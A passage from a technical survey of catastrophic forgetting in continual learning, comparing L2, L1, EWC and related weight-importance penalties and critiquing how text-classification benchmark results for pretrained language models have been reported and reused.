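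An L2 penalty on the squared differences from the anchor weights needs no pass over the old data and stores only those weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed a version called L2-SP for image classifiers in 2018, with the pretrained model, or "starting point", as the anchor. Their main aim was better accuracy on the new task, but the same formula limits forgetting when the anchor is the model after the previous task. Ordinary weight decay instead shrinks weights towards zero, which can erase what the model learned. An L1 penalty replaces the squares with absolute values.

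Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in 2017, scores each weight while the old task is still training. At every step, the slope for a weight times its change gives that weight's share of the fall in the loss. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning*, write the running total and the final score as

ωᵢ = −∫ gᵢ(t) θᵢ′(t) dt and Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

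where Δᵢ is the weight's total change during the task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division turns a fall in loss into something like a curvature. If a single weight with curvature h moves by Δ to its minimum, the loss falls by ½hΔ², and dividing by Δ² leaves ½h. This score costs little to compute, but someone has to record it from the start of training. A pretrained model that a user downloads comes without one.

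Memory-aware synapses, from Aljundi and colleagues in 2018, measures a weight's importance by how sensitive the model's output, instead of the loss, is to changes in that weight. For each example, the method calculates how fast the squared length of the output vector changes with each weight. A weight's importance is the average absolute value of this rate across the examples. The calculation needs no labels, so a user can run it on unlabelled text that resembles the old task.

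In the two-weight model, all three element-wise importance scores for w₂ are zero after task A. The L2 penalty applies equally to both weights and changes each by −1/(2 + μ).

| Penalty while training on B | Weights at the end | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| L2, μ = 2 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| L2, μ = 8 | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
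| EWC, synaptic intelligence or memory-aware synapses, any strength | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The L2 penalty preserves performance on A only by preventing the model from learning B, as it did with the shuffled digits. However, the element-wise scores are less reliable than the last row suggests. If B comes first, the starting weights already solve it, so they never move and synaptic intelligence scores both at zero. Memory-aware synapses also scores both at zero, because the output is 0 and the gradient of its square is zero there. Training on A then makes the model forget B.

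### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

The Fisher information for weight i is an average of squared gradients over the old texts x and over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions:

Fᵢ = mean over x of Σ p(y | x) (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)², summed over the labels y

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe how they computed the Fisher information and released no code, so other researchers wrote their own versions. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them. The exact method needs a separate gradient for every possible label of every example. One shortcut applies this method to only 500 examples. Another draws one label per example from the model's predictions. The "empirical" Fisher uses the true label. Two popular software libraries also use the true label but square the gradient of a whole batch, because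 standard tools make batch gradients easier to obtain than individual ones.

Squaring the average gradient gives a different result from averaging the squared gradients. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, their squares average 1, but the square of their average is 0. If the gradients are independent and have an expected value of zero, squaring the average over a batch of 128 gives a result about 128 times too small.

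The comparison used ten kinds of image split into five tasks, with a separate head for each task and 30 runs per method.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Standard error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.91 | 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57 | 0.72 | 668 |
| One sampled label | 83.77 | 0.72 | 817 |
| True label | 83.28 | 0.77 | 817 |
| True label, whole batches | 83.38 | 0.66 | 667 |
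| No penalty | 69.53 | 1.34 | 627 |

Van de Ven concludes that better computation of the Fisher information could probably improve many published EWC results. There is stronger evidence that the way F is computed affects the best λ than that it affects accuracy at that λ. At their best settings, the exact and true-label versions differ by 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1 point if the runs were independent. But on an easier set of digit tasks, where all five versions reached about 99%, the best λ for the batch version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A researcher who copies λ from a paper that computed F differently may therefore test a penalty that is far too weak or far too strong.

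For a text classifier with four labels, the exact method takes four gradients per text. A model that generates its labels as words selects each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the exact sum is impractical. Work on large language models mostly uses true or sampled labels.

Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight to set its step sizes. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free*, tested whether EWC could reuse this average. On 100 kinds of image split into ten tasks, accuracy was 75.96% with the usual Fisher information and 75.30% with Adam's average. Computing the Fisher information took about 21 minutes, while loading Adam's average took less than a second. Adam's average has a different scale from the Fisher information, and accuracy was only 61.53% when λ was left unchanged.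 At Adam's default setting, the average also covers about the last thousand steps, so it includes gradients from before training finished. All their EWC tests used images and told the model which task it was doing.

### Examples that the model already fits

The true-label Fisher can underestimate how important weights are, especially in well-trained models. Wiest (2026) shows in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that it counts each old example in proportion to the squared size of its loss gradient. An example that the model classifies correctly and confidently has almost no gradient, so it adds almost nothing to the importance of the weights behind that answer. The two-weight model is an extreme case because it fits task A perfectly. Its true-label Fisher is zero for both weights, so EWC would not protect either of them.

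Two remedies appeared in 2026. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the sign of the model's scores while computing the Fisher information, so that a confident right answer counts as a confident wrong one and has a large gradient. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient with respect to the model's output, plus a small constant. For a classifier with two labels and a single score, the contributions of one correctly classified text, apart from how strongly each weight affects the score, are:

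| Confidence in the right label | Exact Fisher | True-label Fisher | Reversed scores | Wiest's version, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1 |

The exact Fisher also falls as confidence rises, but more slowly.

Mislabelled examples can distort which weights the penalty protects. Wiest trained a network with 32 hidden units on 512 points, 5% of which had the wrong label. Those points accounted for 78% of the total true-label Fisher information, compared with 5% when the labels were corrected, so the penalty mostly protected the weights behind the network's mistakes.

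Correcting the flaw has helped more on image tasks than on text tasks. On ten sequences of image tasks, with λ chosen on separate data, Wiest's version had a final accuracy 2.00 points higher than EWC's (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On sequences of three language tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-weight model, the two versions performed about equally.

### Billion-parameter models

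In another experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, Wiest compared EWC with unpenalised sequential fine-tuning on three tasks, including stance classification. Without the penalty, the final average score was 57.6% and forgetting was 11.4 points. With EWC, the score was 59.7% and forgetting was 7.6 points, only a third lower. These results use the best settings found for each method, so they probably overstate EWC's benefit a little.

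Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained all the weights of a two-billion-parameter model on Lithuanian web text. They computed the Fisher information from MMLU, a set of English exam questions, because they did not have the original pretraining data. Without a penalty, the model's scores fell sharply. EWC reduced the drop on all seven English benchmarks and improved scores on the Lithuanian versions of five of them. Some of the gain on English MMLU may come from using its questions to choose which weights to protect.

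The experiment covered penalty strengths (λ) from 100 to a trillion. The model kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems, which the Lithuanian text did not exercise, only when λ was above about a million. Above about 100 billion, the model hardly changed. The useful range was therefore wide, but far from the values near 1 that the Bayesian derivation suggests for datasets of similar size. The experiment did not include an L2 penalty, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the Fisher information and how much from limiting change in general.

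Song and colleagues applied a version of synaptic intelligence to low-rank updates. They first trained each model on general text from the Pile and recorded the importance scores. They then fine-tuned it on a set of questions, penalising changes to the combined matrix W + BA. They measured forgetting by the model's perplexity on general text. Perplexity rises as the model predicts the text less well.

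| After training on medical questions | LLaMA-3.2-3B: perplexity | Accuracy (%) | GPT-J-6B: perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 4.94 | 18.5 | 3.28 | 21.3 |
| General text, then questions, no penalty | 5.15 | 53.1 | 3.37 | 33.7 |
| EWC | 4.79 | 56.4 | 3.38 | 36.5 |
| Song and colleagues' penalty | 4.64 | 55.8 | 3.34 | 36.1 |

Both penalties lowered perplexity on the LLaMA model, and neither made the medical answers worse. GPT-J showed little forgetting to prevent. Song and colleagues' LLaMA result is better than the original model's, probably because the extra training on general text used the same collection as the test.

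Storing an importance score for every weight takes a lot of space. Song and colleagues report 22.65 GB for the Fisher information of GPT-J-6B and 11.97 GB for that of the LLaMA model, compared with 3.5 GB and 1.3 GB for their own scores. Most of the saving seems to come from scoring fewer weights. Song and colleagues analyse two attention matrices in each of GPT-J's 28 layers, and each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At four bytes per weight, their scores for these matrices take up 3.5 GB, and Fisher information for the same matrices would take up just as much.

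The time saving is harder to dismiss. Computing the Fisher information from 20,000 samples took 27 hours for GPT-J, while recording the other scores during five passes of training took 1.15 hours. EWC on all the weights also needs a copy of the anchor, which adds about as much storage again at the same precision. With low-rank updates and the pretrained model as the anchor, that copy is already in memory as the frozen W.

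### Forgetting along the path

A penalty determines where training should end, but performance on the old task also depends on the path the weights take. In the two-weight model, EWC at λ = 1 ends at the joint solution, but performance on task A gets worse along the way. The weights start at their anchor, where the penalty's gradient is zero, so B's loss initially lowers both weights equally. With very small steps, the output on A falls from 1 to 0.73 before it recovers. At λ = 10 it falls only to 0.93. Many programs stop training early to avoid overfitting, and they might stop when the output on A is at its lowest.

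In a deep network, weights that move away from values that suit an earlier task may never return to them. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, illustrates this with another two-parameter model, whose second task has two good solutions, only one of which also preserves the first task. With a little noise in the gradients, training with EWC often ended at the other solution, because early steps had already moved the weights towards it.

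Michel's remedy changes the step instead of the loss. It divides the slope for each weight by Fᵢ + α, where F comes from the old tasks and α is a small damping constant, and then rescales the whole step to its usual length. Weights that matter to old tasks therefore move slowly from the first step. In the report's two-weight example, with α = 0.01 and no penalty, training on B ends at about (0.99, −0.99), which solves B and loses only 1% of the output on A.

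To test this on text, Michel assembled 13 classification datasets, including news topics, product reviews and pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing. Michel used three only to choose settings and trained BERT on the other ten in sequence, with a separate head for each. Average accuracy over three runs was as follows.

| Training method | Ordinary steps (%) | Michel's steps (%) |
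|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 62.1 | 68.7 |
| EWC | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Replay | 73.6 | 69.4 |

Controlling the path with the modified steps alone worked about as well as EWC and did not require stored anchor weights. Combining them with EWC added 0.3 points, less than the spread of 1.2 to 1.3 points between runs, and using them with replay made replay worse. The text results therefore don't show that EWC loses much accuracy along the path. The image results give more support for this idea. On 17 tasks of five image classes each, the modified steps reduced forgetting under EWC from 11.6 to 4.8 points and raised average accuracy from 50.6% to 54.8%. On 47 alphabets, they reduced forgetting from 22.3 to 8.6 points, but average accuracy fell from 71.2% to 67.4% because the network learned some later alphabets less well.

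### L2 penalties in linear regression

Linear regression allows an exact account of what an L2 penalty does. Suppose, as Evron and colleagues do, that one set of weights w* solves every task. Each task trains with half the squared error plus (μ/2) times the squared distance from the previous weights. Setting the slope to zero gives

w_new − w* = μ (H + μI)⁻¹ (w_old − w*)

where H is the new task's curvature matrix and I is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature h, training multiplies the distance from w* by μ/(h + μ). This factor is never greater than 1, so with the penalty, as without it, no task takes the weights further from the joint solution. Without a penalty the factor is 0 in every direction that the task uses, so the penalty slows the approach. In the two-weight example, the distance after training on B is 0.79 with μ = 2, compared with 0.71 without a penalty.

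By the same equation, the penalty prevents a share μ/(h + μ) of the change that training would otherwise make in each direction, and leaves the same share of the new task's error in that direction uncorrected. Task B in the example has only one direction, so at μ = 2 the penalty prevents half the forgetting and leaves half of B unlearned.

With many directions, the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one can be much better. The model learns almost everything in directions where the new task's curvature is far above μ. Where the curvature is far below μ, the weights hardly move, but this does little harm to the new task because its error barely depends on them. If the old task depends mainly on those low-curvature directions, the L2 penalty prevents most of the forgetting and the model still learns the new task almost as well, even though the penalty contains no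 information about the old task. This may help explain why a plain L2 penalty did so well on Zeng and colleagues' biomedical tasks after failing on the shuffled digits.

When the tasks conflict, a fixed penalty strength μ gradually erases the old ones. For example, if a single weight is trained on a series of tasks that each have a curvature of 1 and their own best value, then with μ = 1 each new task moves the weight halfway to its best value. The latest task then contributes half of the result, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. If μ is instead 1 for the second task, 2 for the third and so on, the weight is always the average of all the best values so far, which is the joint solution.

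With more than one weight, a single number μ can make sequential training match joint training only if the old tasks' total curvature is the same in every direction. Replacing μI with the full sum of the old tasks' curvature matrices removes that condition. Because the old losses are exactly quadratic, their sum differs from this penalty only by a constant, so training on the tasks one after another, in any order, gives the same result as joint training. This requires storing a matrix whose number of entries is the square of the number of weights.

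## Text-classification sequences as a test of pretrained models, from 2019

Researchers can use algebra to calculate exactly how much a linear model forgets, but they have to measure forgetting in a pretrained language model. Since 2019, many researchers working on text classification have used the same few public datasets, in a handful of fixed orders, to do this.

### Five datasets, then four, then fifteen

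Testing pretrained models on sequences of text-classification tasks goes back to *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019), which used five datasets that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun had published in 2015.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | News items | 4 topics |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 5 ratings |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 5 ratings |
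| DBpedia | Wikipedia articles | 14 categories |
| Yahoo | Questions and answers | 10 topics |

Yelp and Amazon both use ratings, so de Masson d'Autume and colleagues merged those labels, leaving 33 labels in total. AG News is only a tenth the size of Yahoo, so they drew equal samples of 115,000 training and 7,600 test examples from each dataset. They trained BERT in a single pass over the 575,000 training examples, one dataset at a time, in one of four random orders. The model had a single head for all 33 labels and wasn't told which dataset a text came from, so this was a class-incremental test.

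The shorter version comes from *LFPT5* (Qin and Joty, 2021), which presents a method that replays examples the model itself has generated. Qin and Joty dropped Yelp, switched to T5-large, which writes its labels as words, and trained it on only 16 examples per label, or 528 in all. Later researchers kept their three task orders and call the result the "standard" benchmark, although many train on more examples.

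In *Progressive Prompts*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) assembled a longer sequence of 15 tasks. To the original five they added IMDB film reviews and nine tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two public collections of English language tests. In MNLI, RTE and CB, the model decides whether one statement follows from another. In QQP it decides whether two questions mean the same, in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in WiC whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. In COPA it chooses the more plausible of two alternatives, and in BoolQ and MultiRC it answers questions about a passage. The test has three versions, with 20, 200 or 1,000 training examples per label.

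The table gives the task orders and the final accuracy when all the model's weights were trained in sequence without protection against forgetting. The 15-task scores are for 1,000 examples per label.

| Test | Order of training | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 5 datasets | Yelp, AG News, DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo | 14.8 |
| | DBpedia, Yahoo, AG News, Amazon, Yelp | 27.8 |
| | Yelp, Yahoo, Amazon, DBpedia, AG News | 26.7 |
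| | AG News, Yelp, Amazon, Yahoo, DBpedia | 4.5 |
| T5-large, 4 datasets | DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo, AG News | 32.5 |
| | DBpedia, Amazon, AG News, Yahoo | 37.1 |
| | Yahoo, Amazon, AG News, DBpedia | 50.8 |
| T5-large, 15 datasets | MNLI, CB, WiC, COPA, QQP, BoolQ, RTE, IMDB, Yelp, Amazon, SST-2, DBpedia, AG News, MultiRC, Yahoo | 7.4 |
| | MultiRC, BoolQ, WiC, MNLI, CB, COPA, QQP, RTE, IMDB, SST-2, DBpedia, AG News, Yelp, Amazon, Yahoo | 7.4 |
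| | Yelp, Amazon, MNLI, CB, COPA, QQP, RTE, IMDB, SST-2, DBpedia, AG News, Yahoo, MultiRC, BoolQ, WiC | 7.5 |

BERT averaged 18.4% over the four orders, compared with 73.6% for joint training. In the first order, it ended with 68.7% on Yahoo, the last dataset, and at most 4.3% on each of the others.

The 4.5% average in the fourth order comes partly from BERT's failure to learn DBpedia. BERT scored only 8.1% on that dataset just after training on it. A model trained on DBpedia alone reached 30.5%, while joint training reached 95.9%, so BERT sometimes failed to learn the dataset at all in a single pass. If it had learned DBpedia as well as the joint model did, the average for that order would have been about 22%.

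### Where the 28.5% comes from

Papers on the four-task test usually give lower figures for T5-large than the ones above. Yang and colleagues report 18.9%, 24.9% and 41.7%, an average of 28.5%, as well as 7.4% for fifteen tasks and joint-training scores of 80.0% and 76.5%. These figures had already appeared in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

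Razdaibiedina and colleagues measured the 7.4%. The 28.5% is Qin and Joty's score for prompt tuning, not fine-tuning. Prompt tuning freezes all of T5's weights and trains only a string of extra input vectors, called a soft prompt. They trained one prompt on all four datasets in turn. When Qin and Joty trained all the model's weights, they got the 32.5%, 37.1% and 50.8% in the table, an average of 40.1%. Razdaibiedina and colleagues credit Qin and Joty but put the prompt-tuning scores in a row labelled "Finetune", and later papers have kept that label.

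The mix-up makes penalties on parameter change look more effective than they are. The 40.6% that Razdaibiedina and colleagues list for elastic weight consolidation does come from training every weight, so the penalty appears to add 12 points, whereas it added half a point in Qin and Joty's own comparison.

Other numbers have changed in copying. Wang and colleagues' four-task scores for LFPT5 are exactly 20 points higher in every task order than those Qin and Joty published. Wang and colleagues also renumbered the 15-task orders from 8–10 to 4–6. Their 15-task scores for progressive prompts, a method with a separate prompt for each task, are those Razdaibiedina and colleagues reported for their own orders 4–6, which were for BERT on five datasets.

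Qin and Joty calculated the 40.1% by pooling the four test sets and counting the share of correct answers, rather than by averaging the accuracies on each dataset. Their percentages fit test sets of 1,400 texts for DBpedia, 500 for Amazon and 700 each for Yahoo and AG News, which would give DBpedia 42% of the weight. This explains why the order that ends with DBpedia looks so much better than the others. With equal weight for each dataset, the three orders score 32.1%, 38.8% and 36.6%, an average of 35.8%.

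### Why one model per task scores only 70.0%

In the four-task tables, separate models score ten points below joint training, although they can't forget. Qin and Joty's single-task results suggest that the separate models scored low because they had little training data. With 16 examples per label, T5-large scored 83.2% on AG News, 48.8% on Amazon, 98.2% on DBpedia and 50.1% on Yahoo, an average of 70.1%. Razdaibiedina and colleagues, who first listed the 70.0% for separate models, followed the same set-up, so they either took the figure from Qin and Joty or got a very similar result themselves.

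The weak point is Yahoo, where accuracy averaged 50.1% with a standard deviation of 21.8 points over three runs. That would fit two runs in the mid-60s and one at around 20%. Prompt tuning reached 65.7% on Yahoo, and substituting that figure would raise the average across the four datasets to 74.0%. Most of the remaining shortfall probably comes from the tiny training sets, since the best published results with full training data averaged 84.6% on the same datasets.

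The joint model in the same tables almost certainly had more data. Wang and colleagues report training for one pass in batches of 64. One pass over 528 examples would take about eight steps, far too few to reach 80%. The ten-point lead of joint training is therefore weak evidence that the tasks help one another.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues' results with BERT were similar. Separate models averaged 60.7% and the joint model 73.2%, but the whole difference comes from the failed DBpedia run. On the other four datasets, the separate models were slightly ahead, 68.3% to 67.6%.

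A fair estimate of the loss on four tasks should compare training in sequence with training separate models, using the same data and training the same weights. In Qin and Joty's results, which meet these conditions, full fine-tuning ended at 35.8% in sequence and 70.1% with separate models, with equal weight for each dataset. The loss is 34 points, compared with the 51.5 points between 28.5% and 80.0%.

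### Scores below chance on fifteen tasks

On the longer test, one team measured nearly everything under the same conditions.

| Examples per label | T5-large: sequential (%) | Joint | Separate | BERT-base: sequential (%) | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 | 70.7 | 68.2 | 31.3 | 56.9 | 53.2 |
| 200 | 8.3 | 72.5 | 73.7 | 42.4 | 67.7 | 58.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 41.7 | 69.9 | 63.1 |

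More training data improved T5's joint and separate models but made the sequential result slightly worse.

A direct comparison misleadingly makes BERT appear to forget far less than T5. BERT had a separate head for each task, so it always chose among the right labels and could score points by guessing. Most of the 15 tasks have two or three labels, and guessing evenly among each task's own labels would average about 37%. (This is approximate, because a few of the tasks use scores other than accuracy.) BERT's 41.7% is only about 5 points above chance, while the separate models were 26 points above, so BERT kept roughly a fifth of their margin over chance.

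To average as low as 7.4%, T5 must often have written something that was not a label for the task it was given. A model that did well on the last task and got every other question wrong would average 5% or 6%. The average therefore doesn't show whether a model has forgotten the first fourteen tasks or is only answering them with labels from the fifteenth.

### Order and similarity

The model has no further training after the last task in a sequence that could make it forget that task, so some of the effect of order comes from which dataset is last. Ending on an easy dataset such as DBpedia gives a higher average score than ending on a hard one such as Amazon.

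Task order also affects how much a model forgets of earlier tasks. Qin and Joty's first two orders differ only in the order of the last two datasets, Yahoo and AG News. When T5 trained on Yahoo first, its accuracy on Yahoo fell to 9.4% after it trained on AG News. When it trained on AG News first, its accuracy on AG News was still 57.0% after it trained on Yahoo. AG News's four broad topics have counterparts among Yahoo's ten, which might explain why training on Yahoo caused less forgetting. However, each order was run only once, with its own sample of training examples.

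BERT's results show the effect of task similarity most clearly. In the second order, Amazon came just before Yelp, and BERT kept 57.9% accuracy on Amazon, close to the 60.1% of a model trained on Amazon alone. Accuracy on AG News, which came just before Amazon, fell to 3.1%. In the third order, DBpedia and AG News followed Amazon, and accuracy on Amazon fell to 1.3%. Linear models behave in much the same way when two tasks' inputs point in the same direction. But Amazon and Yelp also had the same five labels, so training on Yelp continued to reinforce the outputs used for Amazon. The experiment can't separate the effect of similar text from that of shared labels.

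Sanchez Lopez, Morales Manzanares and Escalante (2026), in *Task-Oriented Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning in Text Classification*, designed an order by hand for the 15 tasks. They trained a single low-rank update to DistilBERT, a small model, first on sentiment, then on topics and finally on reasoning. The model ended at 60.75%, compared with 66.99% when the order was reversed. Both orders keep similar tasks together, so the six-point difference must have some other cause, and without repeated runs it could be partly chance.

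### Pretraining and model size

Pretraining gives some protection against forgetting. Mehta, Patil and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, compared pretrained and randomly initialised models on sequences of text and image tasks, and the pretrained ones forgot less. They attribute this to wider minima. In the quadratic approximation behind the penalties, the curvature H is smaller around the weights a pretrained model reaches, so a change of a given size raises the old loss by less. The T5 results show how limited this protection can be when nothing restrains the change in the weights.

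The choice of pretrained model also matters. Wu, Caccia and colleagues compared five in *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning* (2022) and found differences between models and between the layers of a single model.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Wang and colleagues' method adds a separate low-rank update for each task. They ran it on four models and compared it with joint training on the four-task test.

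| Model | Sequential, with their method (%) | Joint (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 74.7 | 78.5 | 3.8 |
| T5-large | 75.8 | 80.0 | 4.2 |
| T5-XL (3 billion weights) | 78.6 | 79.9 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 1.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks resist forgetting better. The gaps only weakly support this, since T5-large does no better than T5-base. They also suggest that models built like T5, with one part that processes the text and another that generates the answer, may forget less than LLaMA, because T5-XL scored higher with fewer weights. But LLaMA also scored lower in joint training, and its gap is the smallest of the four. These results don't apply directly to plain sequential fine-tuning, because all four models were trained with Wang and colleagues' method, which limits forgetting.

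Haque (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did test unprotected models and reached the opposite conclusion. Haque trained twelve open models, with between half a billion and 14 billion weights, in sequence on SST-2, CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), MNLI and MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?). Each prompt contained an instruction, and the model wrote the label. Haque defines "learning" as the rise from the original accuracy to the peak, and "forgetting" as the fall from that peak to the final accuracy.

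| Model | Accuracy before | Learning | Forgetting | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.225 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.935 | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
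| Orca-2-7b | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.185 | 0.81 |

Haque argues that larger models learn more but also forget more, and highlights Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights and forgot almost nothing. Forgetting does rise with size among the Qwen models.

The numbers are hard to interpret, though. No model can gain 1.12 in accuracy on one task, so the two middle columns are probably sums over the four tasks. That reading fits Phi-3.5-mini, where a net gain of 0.28 spread over four tasks raises accuracy from 0.69 to 0.76. For Qwen2.5-14B, the same calculation gives a final accuracy of 0.64 rather than the reported 0.80. Haque also doesn't report training-set sizes or repeated runs.

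If the columns are sums, a model that learns more can also lose more. Llama-3.2-1B lost 73% of what it had gained and Llama-3.1-8B lost 70%, so the larger model was no worse on this measure. How model size affects forgetting remains an open question, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### What researchers still use, and what it leaves out

The same datasets were still in use in late 2026. *ICARE* (Duong, Tran and Tran, 2026) trains BERT and similar small models on reduced samples of the original five, again with the Yelp and Amazon labels merged, plus some topics from a collection of newsgroup posts. Sanchez Lopez and colleagues use all 15 tasks but replace the five ratings for Yelp and Amazon with positive and negative. They compare their method's 75.4% with the 69.6% that Wang and colleagues had published for T5-large. DistilBERT reached about 90% on the two-label versions,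 whereas Razdaibiedina and colleagues got about 60% from T5-large on the five-label ones. Averaged over 15 tasks, that difference on two of them accounts for about 4 of the roughly 6 points between the two results.

These tests train on a small fraction of the original datasets. According to *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), MNLI has 393,000 training examples, QQP 363,000 and SST-2 67,000. With 1,000 examples per label, the 15-task test uses less than 1% of MNLI and QQP, and about 3% of SST-2. A penalty strength that works in such a short run may not suit a longer one, where the new task's loss has many more steps to pull the weights away from their anchor. Fifteen tasks is also few for a system updated over years, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs testing on sequences of hundreds of tasks.

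The accuracy matrix for such a sequence covers only the tasks in it, but a language model can also lose abilities that none of those tasks test. Wang and colleagues checked for this with a LLaMA-7B model that had first been trained on general instructions. It scored 37.5% on the four-option MMLU exam questions. After a single low-rank update was trained on the four datasets in sequence, the model scored 23.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

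All of the datasets have been public for years, so a model pretrained on web text may have seen many of the examples, some with their labels. The original T5 did see labelled examples, because Google mixed GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks into its pretraining and left them out only in version 1.1. Razdaibiedina and colleagues used the original because others had found version 1.1 less stable, so nine of their fifteen tasks were not new to the model. This probably raises the scores of joint training and separate models on those nine. Its effect on forgetting is harder to predict. Pretraining may have made those tasks easier to retain, but some of the knowledge the model lost during sequential fine-tuning was knowledge it already had before the sequence began.

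## An L1 penalty on the change in every weight, from 2023

An L1 penalty on parameter change adds the absolute changes in all the weights to the loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + λ Σ |θᵢ − θ*ᵢ|

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ* are the anchor weights and λ is the penalty strength. The L1 penalty, like the plain L2 penalty, needs no importance scores. Chen and colleagues list the computing resources such scores require among the reasons why researchers seldom use regularisation alone on large language models. The L1 penalty is attractive because it can leave all but a few weights exactly unchanged. Whether this preserves performance on an old task depends on which weights change.

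### Soft-thresholding

The effect is easiest to derive for a single weight. Let δ be its change from the anchor. Suppose that the new task's loss has curvature h and would be lowest at a change of d. The total to minimise is

½h(δ − d)² + λ|δ|

Take d to be positive. For any positive δ the slope is h(δ − d) + λ, which is zero at δ = d − λ/h. If d is larger than λ/h, this is the minimum. If d is smaller, the total rises as δ moves away from zero in either direction, so the minimum is at exactly zero. The same argument works for negative d with the signs reversed, which gives

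δ = sign(d) × max(|d| − λ/h, 0)

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. Changes smaller than λ/h become zero, and larger ones shrink by λ/h. An L2 penalty of strength μ instead multiplies every change by h/(h + μ), so it never reduces a change to exactly zero.

The two penalties have different effects because their slopes differ near the anchor. The L2 penalty's slope, μδ, shrinks to zero as the change δ does, while the L1 penalty's slope stays at λ however small the change is. Under the L1 penalty, a weight therefore leaves its anchor only if the slope of the new task's loss there is steeper than λ.

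### Gradient steps and exact zeros

Ordinary training seldom reaches these exact zeros. The penalty's slope is +λ just above the anchor and −λ just below it, and most programs use 0 at the anchor. For a weight with d = 0.2 and h = 1, a penalty strength of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, soft-thresholding gives a change of zero, but gradient descent gives 0.02, 0.008, −0.003, 0.047, 0.033, 0.019 and so on, crossing the anchor repeatedly. A smaller learning rate shrinks these swings but doesn't end them.

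AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, has the same problem and adds two more. It divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so even weights with tiny gradients take steps comparable to the learning rate. Because the penalty is part of the loss, AdamW divides the penalty's slope too, which weakens the pull towards the anchor on weights with large or noisy gradients. Its weight decay also pulls every weight towards zero rather than towards the anchor.

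A proximal step does produce exact zeros. The program first takes a gradient step on the new task's loss alone, then applies the proximal operator. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (Karpel, Evron and colleagues, 2026) defines this operator as the point that minimises the penalty plus a multiple of the squared distance from where the gradient step ended. For an L1 penalty, the operator soft-thresholds the change by the learning rate times λ. In the example, the gradient step takes the weight to 0.02, and the threshold of 0.03 returns it to exactly zero every time. A weight with d = 1 moves to 0.1 and back to 0.07 on the first step, and settles at 0.7.

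Researchers who train without proximal steps can set small changes to zero afterwards, but they then have to choose a cut-off.

### Which weights to leave alone

Suppose the new task's loss has a curvature of 1 in each of four weights and is lowest when they change by 1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05. The table compares an L1 penalty with an L2 penalty just strong enough to raise the new task's loss by the same amount.

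| Penalty | Change in each weight | Rise in new-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.05 | 0 |
| L1, λ = 0.3 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0.071 |
| L2, μ = 0.582 | 0.632, 0.126, −0.063, 0.032 | 0.071 |

If the anchor is at a minimum of the old task's loss, the damage to that task is half the sum, over all weights, of the loss's curvature times the squared change in the weight. The last column shows the least possible damage to the old task for the same damage to the new one. EWC would achieve this here if it used the old task's exact curvature.

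| Old-task curvature of the four weights | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EWC with exact curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 4, 4, 4 | 0.155 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
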